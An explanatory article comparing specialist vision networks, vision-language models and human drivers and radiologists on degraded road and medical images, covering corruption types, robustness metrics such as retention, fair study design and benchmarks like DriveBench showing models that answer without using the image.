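# Multimodal models, specialist networks and human experts on the same degraded driving and medical images

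## The viewers compared and how images are degraded

Car cameras and hospital scanners often produce poor images. Fog, glare, low light or a patient's movement can hide what the viewer needs to see. Three kinds of viewer interpret these images: neural networks built for a single visual task, general models that take both images and text, and trained people such as drivers and radiologists. Researchers ask how much each viewer's performance drops as the images get worse, and whether all three make mistakes on the same images.

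In fog, a car's forward camera might show a grey car stopped ahead as only a faint outline. A detection network either draws a box around the outline and labels it "car" or returns nothing at that spot. A general multimodal model, asked whether the road is clear, answers in a sentence. A person may spot the outline or may conclude only that it is unsafe to drive fast.

Such scenes also occur outside the laboratory. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" driver-assistance system, which relies only on cameras to detect the road. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system either did not detect the conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further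 crashes in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA has moved the case to a fuller engineering analysis, and these concerns are not yet a finding of defect.

### How each viewer reaches an answer

A specialist network is a vision network that developers train for one task, such as detecting pedestrians or classifying mammograms. It takes an image and returns a fixed kind of output. A detector returns boxes, each with a class and a score, while a classifier returns a score for every class on its list. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current detector that reduces the image to coarser grids of features and predicts boxes and classes directly from those grids. Older two-stage detectors first proposed regions that might contain an object and then classified each region, which was accurate but slow. The YOLO26 models take 1.7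 to 11.8 milliseconds per image on a common graphics chip.

Under the training scheme of earlier YOLO versions, an object smaller than the spacing of a coarse grid could fall between grid points, and the network then learned nothing from it. Jocher and colleagues added a rule that guarantees small objects some training signal. This matters for degraded road images because small objects are usually far away, and fog hides distant objects first.

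A vision-language model takes images and text as input. The term covers two quite different designs, and results for one do not necessarily apply to the other.

One design matches images to text. The original example is CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* introduced in 2021. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector. To classify a radiograph, a user writes one description per possible answer ("a chest X-ray with pneumonia", "a normal chest X-ray"). Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, give the calculation for medical models of this type. The model computes the cosine similarity between the image vector *f* and each text vector *g*, *f·g* / (‖*f*‖ ‖*g*‖), and picks the description with the highest value. The model can only choose from the list and writes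 no sentences. *BiomedCLIP* (2023) applies the same design to medicine, using 15 million image-text pairs from 4.4 million scientific articles for training.

The other design converses. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, breaks it into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. In Qwen3-VL, an open model that the Qwen Team describes in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the encoder turns the image into a grid of features. A small two-layer network then merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one "visual token", a vector of the same size as the vectors that stand for pieces of text. The language model reads visual tokens and text together and produces its answer one piece at a time. Writing *v* for the visual tokens and *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on for the pieces of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is

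*p*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ | *v*, question) = ∏ *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁, *v*, question).

Every word therefore depends on the image, the question and the words already written, but the formula doesn't fix how much weight the image gets. The language model has also learned a great deal from its training data. The Qwen Team trained the full system on about a trillion tokens in its main multimodal stage, mixing image data with plain text, and added a large collection about animals, landmarks, vehicles and other well-defined things. If fog hides the top of a pole at a junction, a model of this kind can still answer "traffic light" because junctions tend to have them. The answer may well be right even though it didn't come from the image.

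Specialist and general models are not as distinct as these descriptions suggest. One version of Jocher and colleagues' detector accepts text prompts for classes outside a fixed list. Networks without language can also take shortcuts. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which image-only medical classifiers relied on scanner artefacts and other signals that happened to correlate with disease.

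The third viewer is a person with relevant training, either a driver or a reader (the usual term for a clinician who interprets images in a study). People also use experience to fill gaps. A driver expects pedestrians near a school, and a radiologist knows where pneumonia tends to appear. But study conditions remove some of what they normally rely on. A driver at the wheel sees movement and can slow down to gain time, while a participant looking at a still frame can do neither.

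Human viewers also make mistakes. Lotfinia and colleagues tested all three kinds of viewer on chest radiographs: conversational vision-language models, an image-only classifier, and radiologists who saw the same displays. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026), which did not include a specialist network, found a smaller gap. Its best conversational model answered 57% of questions correctly, compared with a human baseline of 62.5%.

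### What each corruption takes away

A corruption is a change that lowers image quality without changing the correct answer. A stopped car is still there in fog, and a fracture is still there when the patient's movement blurs the image. Severity is how strongly a corruption is applied, and benchmarks usually define a few levels of it.

Fog and darkness mainly lower contrast. Fog shifts every pixel towards the same pale grey, and darkness compresses the scene into a narrow range of dark values, so an object's edge differs less from its background. In medical images, inconsistent exposure settings and changes in lighting during acquisition cause similar problems. Large shapes often remain visible despite the lower contrast.

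Blur averages neighbouring pixels, which removes edges and texture but leaves broad areas of light and dark roughly in place. Camera shake and fast movement cause it on the road, and patient movement is the usual cause in a scanner. Some diagnoses depend entirely on fine detail, such as tiny calcium deposits in a breast. In one reader study, researchers blurred mammograms and gave the same images to radiologists and specialist networks.

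Noise adds detail that was never in the scene. Imam and colleagues attribute noise in medical images to low light during acquisition and bit errors in sensors. A viewer must decide which specks are real, and a network may respond to specks a person would ignore. Occlusion hides a region completely, as when mud covers part of a lens. It also fits the definition of a corruption awkwardly. If a black square covers the only sign of disease, the correct answer stays the same, but no viewer can find it in the image, so a correct reply is a guess or an inference from context.

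Digital processing also degrades images. Compression and pixelation replace fine structure with blocks, and resizing can distort an image in ways people barely notice.

How bad an image looks is a poor guide to how badly a model will do on it. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of image change, most of them at three severities, to the images in general multiple-choice questions. It tested conversational vision-language models but no specialist networks or human participants. Averaged over nine models, strong darkening lowered scores by 1.6 percentage points on the more visual of its two question sets, while mild "glass blur", which scrambles pixels locally as frosted glass does, lowered them by 8.1. The largest drops, up to 34 points, came from resampling and geometric distortion. The images were not road scenes or medical scans, so the numbers may not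 transfer, but they make it hard to treat severity as a single scale from easy to difficult for every viewer.

Models also differ in how much accuracy they lose when images are degraded. On medical questions in *MedFM-Robust* (2026), Gemini-2.5-flash had the highest accuracy on clean images but lost 36.1 points under corruption, while GPT-4o-mini and the medical models lost fewer than eight. Each benchmark defines its own severity levels, so a level such as severity 3 is not equivalent across benchmarks.

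### Synthetic and natural degradation

Most of these experiments use synthetic degradation, in which a researcher damages a clean image with software. Imam and colleagues applied seven corruption types at five severities to five medical datasets, which gave 175 corrupted test sets. The main advantage is that every damaged image has a clean original, so the correct answer is known and a change in a viewer's answer must come from the damage. All viewers can also look at the same pixels. Imam and colleagues insist that developers keep the corrupted images out of training, since a model could otherwise learn the particular filters.

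Natural degradation is already in the image when the camera or scanner records it, so there is no clean version of the same image for comparison. Foggy roads also have slower traffic, headlights switched on and sometimes wet surfaces. If a detector does worse on foggy footage than on clear footage, some of the difference may come from these changes in the scene. Synthetic fog leaves the scene unchanged, but fog made with a simple filter may not thicken with distance or scatter headlights as real fog does. The difference between synthetic and natural degradation varies by corruption. JPEG compression, for example, is the same operation in a benchmark as in a hospital archive.

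Whether an image counts as naturally degraded also depends on the equipment. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2026) defined reduced visibility as circumstances the vehicle cannot clear, such as airborne obscurants or light sources that stop the system from classifying objects or the path ahead. The agency noted that wipers and headlights can deal with some rain and darkness. They cannot improve a saved image, so a dark frame in a model test counts as degraded even if a real car's headlights would have lit the scene.

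### Two opposing expectations

A general model may handle unfamiliar images better than a specialist because it has been trained on more varied ones. A specialist learns from a fairly narrow set of images and may rely on patterns that hold only there, whereas a general model can learn from hundreds of millions of captioned images from many sources. In the best-known support for this idea, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photo collection, and accuracy on seven shifted image sets. In medicine, *BiomedCLIP* was better at detecting pneumonia than a model built specifically for radiology, even though BiomedCLIP's training was broader.

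The CLIP result may not extend to degraded images, because its "natural distribution shifts" are images from a different source or in a different style. A sharp pencil sketch, for example, is unusual but not degraded. Outside natural shifts of this kind, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally failed to improve on standard image classifiers. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that CLIP's success on sketches and other renditions was largely due to similar images in its training data. If that holds for degraded images too, web-scale training should help more with foggy streets, which people often photograph and post, than with motion-blurred radiographs, which they presumably do not.

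The opposing expectation is that a model can use language knowledge to answer without seeing the image. Lotfinia and colleagues found clear cases of this on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs. A medical language model that received only the questions scored 55.3%. Two of the five multimodal systems scored lower, and one of them answered "Yes" to every question it answered. Three of the five did change their answers in line with the image, but even they kept about half of their originally correct answers when the researchers swapped in a radiograph with the opposite label.

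A model can keep its accuracy as fog thickens either because it can still interpret the image or because it never used the image. For example, a system that always says "Yes" gives the same answers under any amount of blur. A small loss of accuracy is therefore weak evidence of robustness until someone checks that the image affected the answers. This is a central concern of DriveBench, a test of vision-language models on degraded driving scenes.

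### Why it matters which images fail

An average score is useful for choosing between models but much less useful to a person who has to supervise one. Suppose a model and its supervisor look at the same 100 images and each misjudges ten. The model's accuracy is 90% however much their errors overlap, but the overlap affects how many of its mistakes the supervisor can catch. If they misjudge the same ten images, the supervisor catches none. If they misjudge different images, the supervisor could in principle catch all ten. If their errors are unrelated, they will both misjudge about one image, which leaves about nine mistakes to catch.

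Average accuracy can also hide changes in which images a model gets right. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models under 19 corruptions at five severities and found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy, partly through unstable switches from wrong answers to right ones. A model that gains five images and loses four has slightly higher accuracy, but a supervisor who had learned where to trust it now faces changed results on nine images.

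A supervisor can catch an error only if they are looking for it. When the image is poor for the model but clear to the person, the person has little reason to suspect trouble. They can plainly see the car ahead and may naturally assume the system has seen it too. NHTSA raised a version of this problem in its letter, writing that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system's ability to detect hazards, or that it was up to them to step in. Thick fog is more dangerous in one respect, since neither the driver nor the system can see the obstacle, but the driver can at least tell that visibility is bad and slow down.

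## Measuring sensitivity to degradation fairly

Subtracting each viewer's score on degraded images from its score on clean ones works well enough as a comparison when the viewers have similar clean scores. But people and models often start far apart, and subtraction can then make the weaker viewer look more robust.

### Drop, relative drop and retention

Let *A*₀ be a viewer's accuracy on clean images and *A*ₛ its accuracy on the corrupted versions at severity *s*. The accuracy drop is

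*D* = *A*₀ − *A*ₛ

and the relative drop expresses the same loss as a share of the starting score:

*D* / *A*₀.

Some papers instead report the share that remains, *A*ₛ / *A*₀, which *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) calls relative robustness.

Both measures include points that a viewer would score without looking. Retention leaves them out. If *b* is the score of a viewer that ignores the image, retention is the share of above-baseline accuracy that survives:

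*R* = (*A*ₛ − *b*) / (*A*₀ − *b*).

A value of 1 means that the viewer lost nothing, and 0 means that it now does no better than the baseline.

Suppose a person and a model answer the same three-option questions about road scenes. Fog lowers the person's accuracy from 92% to 74% and the model's from 58% to 57%. Random guessing would score 33.3%, but always giving the most common answer would score 50%, because that answer is correct for half the questions.

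| Measure | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 18 points | 1 point |
| Relative drop | 19.6% | 1.7% |
| Retention above chance (33.3%) | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Retention above a constant answer (50%) | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Clean margin over a constant answer | 42 points | 8 points |

The first four rows all favour the model because, as the last row shows, it started only 8 points above a constant answer. It could lose only that much before doing no better than one. The person started 42 points above, lost 18, and still scored higher in fog than the model did in clear weather. Changing the baseline lowers both retention figures without changing their order, so a retention figure is hard to interpret without the clean margin, *A*₀ − *b*, beside it.

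A small margin also makes retention unstable. If the example uses 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the model's clean score runs from about 48% to 67%. That range includes 50%, so the model may have had no margin, which would make the ratio meaningless.

Saxena and colleagues set *b* to the model's score with the image removed, and their results show that a smaller drop can accompany lower retention. For the conversational model Qwen3-VL-4B, the worst corruption on the more visual question set lowered the score by 26.3 points, a little over half of the 48.2-point margin. On the other set, which relies on reasoning and expert knowledge, the worst drop was 7.4 points, but the margin was only 7.1, so the model did slightly worse with the corrupted image than with no image. Averaged over all corruptions, the same model appeared to gain 6.8% of its margin on that set, which is about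 half a percentage point, or two or three of the 532 questions.

Another option is to compare each network with a fixed reference network. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2018, divides a network's errors on corrupted images by those of AlexNet, an early image classifier. A second version counts only the errors that corruption adds. Newer networks made fewer errors in total, but by the second version, robustness itself appeared to have declined between AlexNet and the later ResNet. A buyer choosing a system for foggy roads would probably care more about total errors.

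All of these figures miss switches between right and wrong answers on individual images. Per-image retention, the share of originally correct answers that stay correct, measures the losses. In the example, the model might have lost one of its 58 correct answers, for a retention of 98%, or lost 20 and gained 19 others, for a retention of 66% with the same one-point drop. Sui and colleagues also track whether such changes persist as severity rises.

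Per-image retention is also biased, because some of the original correct answers were lucky guesses. A model that reliably answers 40 of 100 three-option questions correctly and guesses the rest will get about 60 right. If a harmless change to the images only reshuffles its guesses, it will still get about 47 of those 60 right. Its per-image retention is then 78%, even though its accuracy has not changed.

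### The constant-answer problem

The 50% baseline in the example is low for driving data, because cars mostly go straight. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, looked at a group of questions in the DriveLM dataset about where the car carrying the camera will go next, and found that the answer to about 78.6% of them was "Going Straight". A model that scores 80% on these questions does 1.4 points better than always giving that answer. If fog removed everything the model gets from the image and the model then answered "Going Straight" every time, its accuracy would drop by 1.4 points. Training on such data makes a model more likely to do this, since it rewards learning the majority answer.

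The same problem is worse in medical images. Most screening mammograms are normal, so a system that calls every mammogram normal is nearly always right but misses every cancer.

Xie and colleagues resampled the questions in their benchmark, DriveBench, to even out the answers. This lowers the score for always giving the same answer towards chance, so the accuracy of a model or person who uses the image has further to fall when the image is degraded. However, the score no longer estimates accuracy on an ordinary drive, where turns are rare. Reporting accuracy separately for each correct answer removes the need to resample, because a constant answer then scores 100% on one class and zero on the others.

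How researchers select the questions also matters. Xie and colleagues removed many questions that need more than one frame and gave priority to those that GPT-4o, a conversational model, could answer, taking its success as a sign that the frame held enough information. This is a reasonable way to remove bad questions, but it favours GPT-4o on clean images. It may then exaggerate the model's drop on degraded ones, since some of its correct answers will have been guesses. Sui and colleagues selected questions whose answers change when the image is corrupted. Their set is useful for studying how models fail, but it cannot show how often they fail on ordinary images.

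### Giving people and models the same test

A radiologist who has seen a clear scan may recognise the blurred copy and recall the diagnosis, so the second reading no longer measures the effect of blur. To avoid this, each person can see each case in only one version, with the versions rotated so that every case appears equally often in each. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) used this design for poses in its timed test, showing each observer each object in only one pose and balancing the poses across observers. Observers then saw the same pictures again without a time limit. The paper considers any benefit from the earlier viewing negligible because the untimed task was very easy, but that argument would not apply to a hard diagnosis.

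In a paired reader design, the same readers see the clear and degraded versions of each image, usually several weeks apart. Comparing each reader with themselves removes differences in skill, but it doubles the reading time, and readers may remember a striking case. *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017) instead showed each image at maximum distortion first and reduced the distortion only after a wrong answer. People therefore never saw a clear version before a degraded one, although they may still have learned something from each failed attempt. This method measures how much distortion a person can tolerate on each image rather than accuracy.

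If a model keeps no memory between tests, researchers can test it on every version of every image and calculate its per-image retention directly. They cannot do this for people in a once-only design, because each person sees only one version of each image. Researchers can instead compare group averages, or fit a statistical model that separates the effects of reader, case and corruption, as the mammogram study does.

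The answer format and the amount of practice must also match. If a person picks one of three answers while a model writes a free reply, part of the difference in their results comes from the format. In one experiment in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020), people completed 48 practice trials when a new line colour first appeared and received feedback after every trial. A model that gets only a written instruction has had less preparation for the test, even if its general training was extensive.

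Viewing time can change the result considerably. *Can Deep Learning Recognize Subtle Human Activities?* (2020) showed people images for 50, 150, 400 or 800 milliseconds, and accuracy rose with time. *SATBench* (2022) tested people on images with colour changes, noise and blur, using five time limits between 500 and 1,500 milliseconds. Vision scientists often use very short exposures to limit the brain's repeated processing of an image, which makes the task more like a single pass through a network. Short exposures suit studies of how vision works, but they are a poor guide to a radiologist's performance because radiologists can zoom in and look again.

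Display and resolution raise a similar difficulty. Many models shrink an image before processing it, which can hide mild blur or erase a small lesion. A radiologist might see the full-resolution scan on a clinical monitor, while a crowd worker might see it on a laptop in a bright room. Researchers can give every model and person the reduced image to compare interpretation alone, or give each its normal input to compare whole systems. Either approach is fair if the study reports which one it used.

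Who labels the images also matters, because scoring against human labels rewards agreement with people. For *Can Deep Learning Recognize Subtle Human Activities?*, three people agreed on each label with no time limit, and a separate test measured other people under time pressure. If radiologists label clean scans and other radiologists then read degraded copies, any mistake the profession tends to share counts as correct, and a model that avoids it is marked wrong. Where available, a biopsy or later follow-up gives a more independent answer.

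Small human samples leave wide margins of error. A radiologist who gets 74 of 100 degraded images right has a 95% interval of roughly 65% to 82%. More images would narrow that radiologist's interval, but estimating how others would perform takes more readers. Excluding participants can also shift the human score. The activity study dropped participants who scored significantly below the rest, which removes inattentive workers but also raises the average. A separate attention check is safer because it does not depend on the score under study.

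### A requirement based on what people can see

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), Hu, Salay and colleagues tried to use human performance as a pass mark for machine vision. If a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, they argue, it should not affect the machine's either. An earlier paper, *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (2020), applied the idea to an object detector.

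They needed a common scale for very different corruptions, since a setting of 5 for frost has nothing to do with a setting of 5 for blur. Their measure of visual change, Δᵥ, builds on an image-quality formula called Visual Information Fidelity (VIF). VIF estimates how much of the information a person could extract from the original is still available in the altered image. For visible damage,

Δᵥ = 1 − VIF,

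and Δᵥ is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. The scale runs from 0 for no loss to 1 for a total loss of visual information.

The first of the two requirements, correctness-preservation, uses a threshold *t*c, the largest visual change that leaves human accuracy intact. For images whose visual change Δᵥ is at most *t*c, the machine's average accuracy must be at least as high as its accuracy on the originals. The second, prediction-preservation, compares the machine's answers on each altered image and its original. Up to a separate threshold, *t*p, these answers must agree at least as often as they do for the smallest changes. Checking this second requirement doesn't require correct labels, so a developer could do it with unlabelled footage from a deployed car.

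To find the thresholds, Hu and colleagues asked roughly 2,000 crowd workers whether photographs contained a car. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The main experiment applied eight corruptions to ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 pairs of original and corrupted images for each corruption and five people per image, which produced 80,000 answers. They then grouped the images by Δᵥ, smoothed the results and used a statistical test to find where human performance fell significantly.

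People tolerated a great deal of most kinds of degradation. The accuracy threshold was 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.94 for JPEG compression, 0.91 for Gaussian noise and 0.84 for frost, but only 0.48 for random colour changes. For brightness, the paper's table gives 0.87 and its text 0.8. The thresholds were similar when the researchers repeated the analysis on random subsets of the photographs. They did not carry over to CIFAR-10, a set of very low-resolution images, where the JPEG threshold was 0.60. Thresholds measured on car photographs are therefore no guide to what radiologists tolerate on a scan.

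None of the 13 image classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the test was extremely strict. ResNet50 scored 99.53% on clean images and 99.08% under Gaussian noise within the human range, a gap of 0.45 points with a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass with that much uncertainty, a model would have to score about a full point higher on noisy images than on clean ones, which was impossible for ResNet50 because its clean score was less than half a point below 100%. The gaps are more informative than the pass/fail results. They ranged from about 0.1 to 8 points, with the largest on CIFAR-10.

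The requirements also have a loophole. A system that always answers "not a car" satisfies both, because each compares a machine only with itself. Even a high score may be little better than this constant answer, which would score 90% if the test kept CIFAR-10's proportion of one car in every ten images. On that assumption, the classifier with the largest gap lost about 86% of its margin over the constant answer when contrast changes reduced its score from 99.4% to 91.3%. Requiring a minimum score above the constant answer's would close the loophole.

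Another weakness is that the threshold marks where a decline in human performance becomes detectable. With more participants, the test would detect smaller declines, so the range that people appear to tolerate would shrink even if their eyesight were the same. Setting an acceptable loss in advance, say two points, would avoid this.

Checking whether answers stay the same revealed a weakness that accuracy missed. On JPEG-compressed CIFAR-10 images, one classifier ranked second of seven on accuracy, both in an existing benchmark and under correctness-preservation, but last on keeping its answers the same. The experiment tested crowd workers and image classifiers. It included no vision-language models and tested nobody as a driver or radiologist.

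### Later work by the same group

Saying whether a photograph contains a car is much simpler than finding every pedestrian in a street. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extended the requirement to object detection by splitting it into locating an object and naming it. The precision of the whole task is then the product of the two parts:

precision of detection = precision of location × precision of naming, given the location.

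People locate and name objects in separate tasks, each with its own time limit, so slow box-drawing does not count against their ability to recognise objects. Two person detectors had the same overall score, 0.39, but different weaknesses. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully they met each requirement, one scored 0.77 for location and 0.84 for naming, and the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. The human data cover fewer kinds of degradation than the method can, since the supporting page *Human Experiment* lists only frost and brightness.

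Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, replaced the pass mark with a comparison across the whole range of Δᵥ. They tested 7,718 crowd workers on 14 corruptions, again showing each image for 200 milliseconds and repeating no photograph, and asked them to choose among 16 categories. The 21 networks were mostly image classifiers, though one was a CLIP model, and none was conversational.

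For each viewer they plotted accuracy against Δᵥ and measured the area under the curve. Let *H* be the area under the human curve, and *L* the area by which it lies above the model's curve wherever people do better. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index is

HMRI = 1 − *L* / *H*.

A score of 1 means the model matches or beats people at every level of damage. A companion index, the Model Robustness Superiority Index, is the area by which the model leads divided by the total area under the model's curve. Reporting the two indices separately prevents a lead on severely damaged images from offsetting a failure on mildly damaged ones.

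No network reached an accuracy HMRI of 1 for Gaussian noise, although three did better than people once Δᵥ passed about 0.85, where the noise had destroyed most of what people rely on. The gaps between networks and people were largest for blur. Four kinds of noise affected people in much the same way, but most networks did better, relative to people, with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise.

The study also found gaps in ImageNet-C, the standard set of corrupted photographs, which applies each corruption at five fixed severities. For motion blur, those images covered only 33% of the Δᵥ range, compared with 97% for the new test set. Coverage can change how networks rank. Under Gaussian noise, the order of two networks reversed when Shen and colleagues tested the full range.

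The new indices have limits. HMRI uses raw accuracy, so guessing scores only about 0.07 with 16 categories but would score at least 0.5 with two. Δᵥ doesn't work for geometric distortion, which caused some of the largest drops in Saxena and colleagues' tests. Every network was more consistent than people when the damage was slight, but this is partly because a network always gives the same answer to the same image. No participant saw two versions of a photograph, so the human figure compares answers from different people, who sometimes disagree even about a clear picture.

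Retraining on the new images raised one ordinary classifier's HMRI for glass blur from 0.57 to 0.77, so the gap can shrink. Imam and colleagues' objection still applies, however, because the model may have learned the particular filter. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (Hu, Di Sandro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general definition of reliability for the formal safety arguments that developers prepare before deployment. It requires performance to stay "reasonably unaffected" by changes such as frost or dimmer light, where "reasonably" leaves room for an agreed tolerance.

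### What a sound three-way study would contain

A workable study could take 400 cases and make four versions of each, one clean and three degraded, for 1,600 images. Twelve radiologists or drivers would each see every case once, with 100 cases in each version. The version of each case would rotate across participants so that every image had three human readings. A specialist network and a conversational model would process all 1,600 images, and researchers would also score both models on the same set of images that each person saw.

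In a fair test, all viewers would answer the same question with the same options, including "cannot tell" if any of them may use it. Nobody would choose cases according to which viewer got them right. The correct answers would come from evidence outside the test image, such as a biopsy or a second sensor on the car. Severity could be set by a formula like Δᵥ, by how difficult people find the images, or by radiologists' judgement, as in the medical benchmark MedQ-Deg. At least one level should be bad enough to make people fail. The test would also include a smaller set of naturally poor images to check whether the synthetic results hold outside the laboratory.

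The models would also need a text-only control and, where possible, a test with the relevant object removed from the picture. Results would include the clean margin over a constant answer, the drop, retention, and intervals that account for variation across both readers and cases. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological AI evaluations, has a checklist for human participants that transfers easily. It covers how many people took part, how they were recruited, their qualifications and resources, and how their test differed from the model's. The study should also publish each viewer's answer and confidence for every image, so that others can compare errors image by image.

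## Stable scores without use of the image

Robustness is only apparent when a score stays stable under corruption because the answers never depended on the image. Real robustness can produce the same scores at every level of corruption, so researchers have to remove or replace the image to tell the two apart. Two studies that did this also tested people, one on road scenes and the other on chest radiographs.

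### People and models on degraded road scenes

In DriveBench, Xie and colleagues ask 1,261 questions about 200 keyframes, each a single moment recorded by up to six cameras around a car. Perception questions are about what another road user is doing (turning left, turning right or going ahead) or which objects matter in the scene. Behaviour questions are about the steering and speed of the car itself, and the rest cover prediction and planning. The researchers applied 15 synthetic corruptions, including fog, snow, darkness, water on the lens, motion blur, compression and lost camera frames. In another test, they replaced every image with a black one, so the model had only the text of the question.

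The test included twelve conversational vision-language models, two of them with extra training on driving data, but no specialist networks. People answered the multiple-choice perception and behaviour questions on a sample of 15 of the 200 keyframes, so the human averages are based on far fewer images than the models' averages.

| Viewer and measure | Clean | Corrupted (average) | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
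| People, perception score | 47.67 | 38.32 | not tested |
| GPT-4o, perception score | 35.37 | 35.25 | 36.48 |
| People, perception accuracy | 93.3% | 60.9% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, perception accuracy | 59.0% | 56.7% | 59.5% |
| People, behaviour score | 69.51 | 54.09 | not tested |
| GPT-4o, behaviour score | 45.40 | 44.33 | 50.03 |
| GPT-4o, behaviour accuracy | 25.5% | 24.5% | 24.0% |

The accuracy figures under corruption are averages of the 15 separate results. People lost about a third of their perception accuracy, while GPT-4o hardly changed. In fog the order reversed, with people at 33.3% and GPT-4o at 61.0%. GPT-4o's result in fog is no evidence that it saw anything, because it scored 59.5% on black images. Its accuracy on the behaviour questions had little room to fall, because it was already about the 25% expected from choosing randomly among the four options.

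Other models reacted differently to the black images. Xie and colleagues compare the perception accuracy of seven models with and without images. Four stayed within 2.5 points of their clean score, while the other three lost between 20.5 and 37 points. The largest model, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, far below the 50% it would have scored by always answering "going ahead". Lost information alone can't explain so large a fall, so the model must have declined to answer or switched to a different default. It also dropped to 29.5% when the corruption blacked out camera frames but scored 61.5% in rain, which at least shows that it reacted to a missing image.

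### How the marking rewarded invented detail

GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, marked each reply out of 100 against written criteria, so the scores in the table are not percentages of correct answers. On a multiple-choice perception question, the right option earned 50 points. The explanation could earn up to 50 more for identifying and locating the object, noting the conditions and reasoning clearly. People only picked an option, so they could earn at most 50, and their 47.67 on clean images was close to that maximum.

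GPT-4o's score of 35.37 is the average of 41.87 on multiple-choice questions and 28.87 on open questions. People did not answer the open questions, so the gap between their score and GPT-4o's is hard to interpret. Xie and colleagues also report accuracy. The change in each model's score, or in people's, is more informative because the marking scheme stays the same for each.

The scoring scheme could not detect made-up explanations. In one example, Xie and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL-72B about an object at given coordinates. With a clean image, it answered that a car was going ahead, and with a black image it gave the same answer and added that it saw no sign of turning. Both replies scored 75 points. In a planning example with the image, the model mistook a motorcycle for a stop sign and scored 43. Without the image, it guessed that the object was a pedestrian or something stationary, recommended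 slowing down, and scored 77.

### Where the guesses came from

DriveBench's questions contain some of the information needed to answer them. They identify each object by camera and coordinates, and an object near the middle of the front camera's view is often a vehicle going ahead. In their supplementary material, Xie and colleagues removed this clue by drawing a red box around the object and asking about "the object inside" it. With black images, this change lowered the smaller Qwen2-VL-7B's score by 6.5 points, from 56.5% to 50.0%, because the model now answered "going ahead" every time.

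The box test also showed some sensitivity to corruption. With coordinates in the question, corruption lowered this model's average accuracy from 59.0% to 58.2%. With boxes, it lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 52.9%. This second drop is small in absolute terms, but it removed about half of what the model had gained from seeing the image, because its accuracy before corruption was only six points above that of a constant answer. Xie and colleagues describe the result as largely unchanged. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because the test used 200 questions and one model.

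When the researchers added two earlier frames to each question, the same model scored 61.0% on clean images and 51.5% on black ones, widening the gap from 2.5 to 9.5 points. Part of the apparent robustness in DriveBench may therefore come from asking about movement using a single still image, which often contains little evidence of movement even when it is clean.

Training can also teach a model to give common answers regardless of the image. DriveLM-Agent is a conversational model fine-tuned on driving questions, most of which have the answer "going ahead". It scored 95.6% on the original, unbalanced perception questions, and still scored 90.7% when Xie and colleagues set to zero all the visual features that reach the language model. When they blacked out the pixels instead, it scored 64.9%. The encoder still turns a black image into features, and these were probably unlike anything in the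 training data, so they may have disrupted the model's answers more than zeros did.

The same model depended more on the image for behaviour questions, where its accuracy fell from 58.8% to 35.9% without visual features. Although it was fine-tuned on the dataset from which DriveBench took its keyframes, it got only 40.0% of DriveBench's rebalanced perception questions right with clean images, less than it would have scored by always answering "going ahead".

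### What changed when the question named the corruption

The models rarely mentioned poor image quality unless the question did. Xie and colleagues tested this by mentioning the corruption in the question, for example by referring to a snowy day. Most models then became less accurate. GPT-4o lost 9.0 points in fog and 13.0 in darkness, and LLaVA-NeXT lost 19.6 on average. Some replies now stated that the question could not be answered from the image.

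These drops are partly a good sign, because a refusal scores nothing on a multiple-choice question but may be more useful than a confident guess on a real road. The mention of snow may have led the model to take the damage in the image into account, or it may have made the model more cautious regardless of the image. Mentioning fog in a question about a clear image would help separate these explanations.

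LLaVA-1.5 hardly changed when the question named the corruption. When asked directly, its smaller version identified the type of weather corruption 69.7% of the time, but its driving answer was still "going ahead" whatever the image showed.

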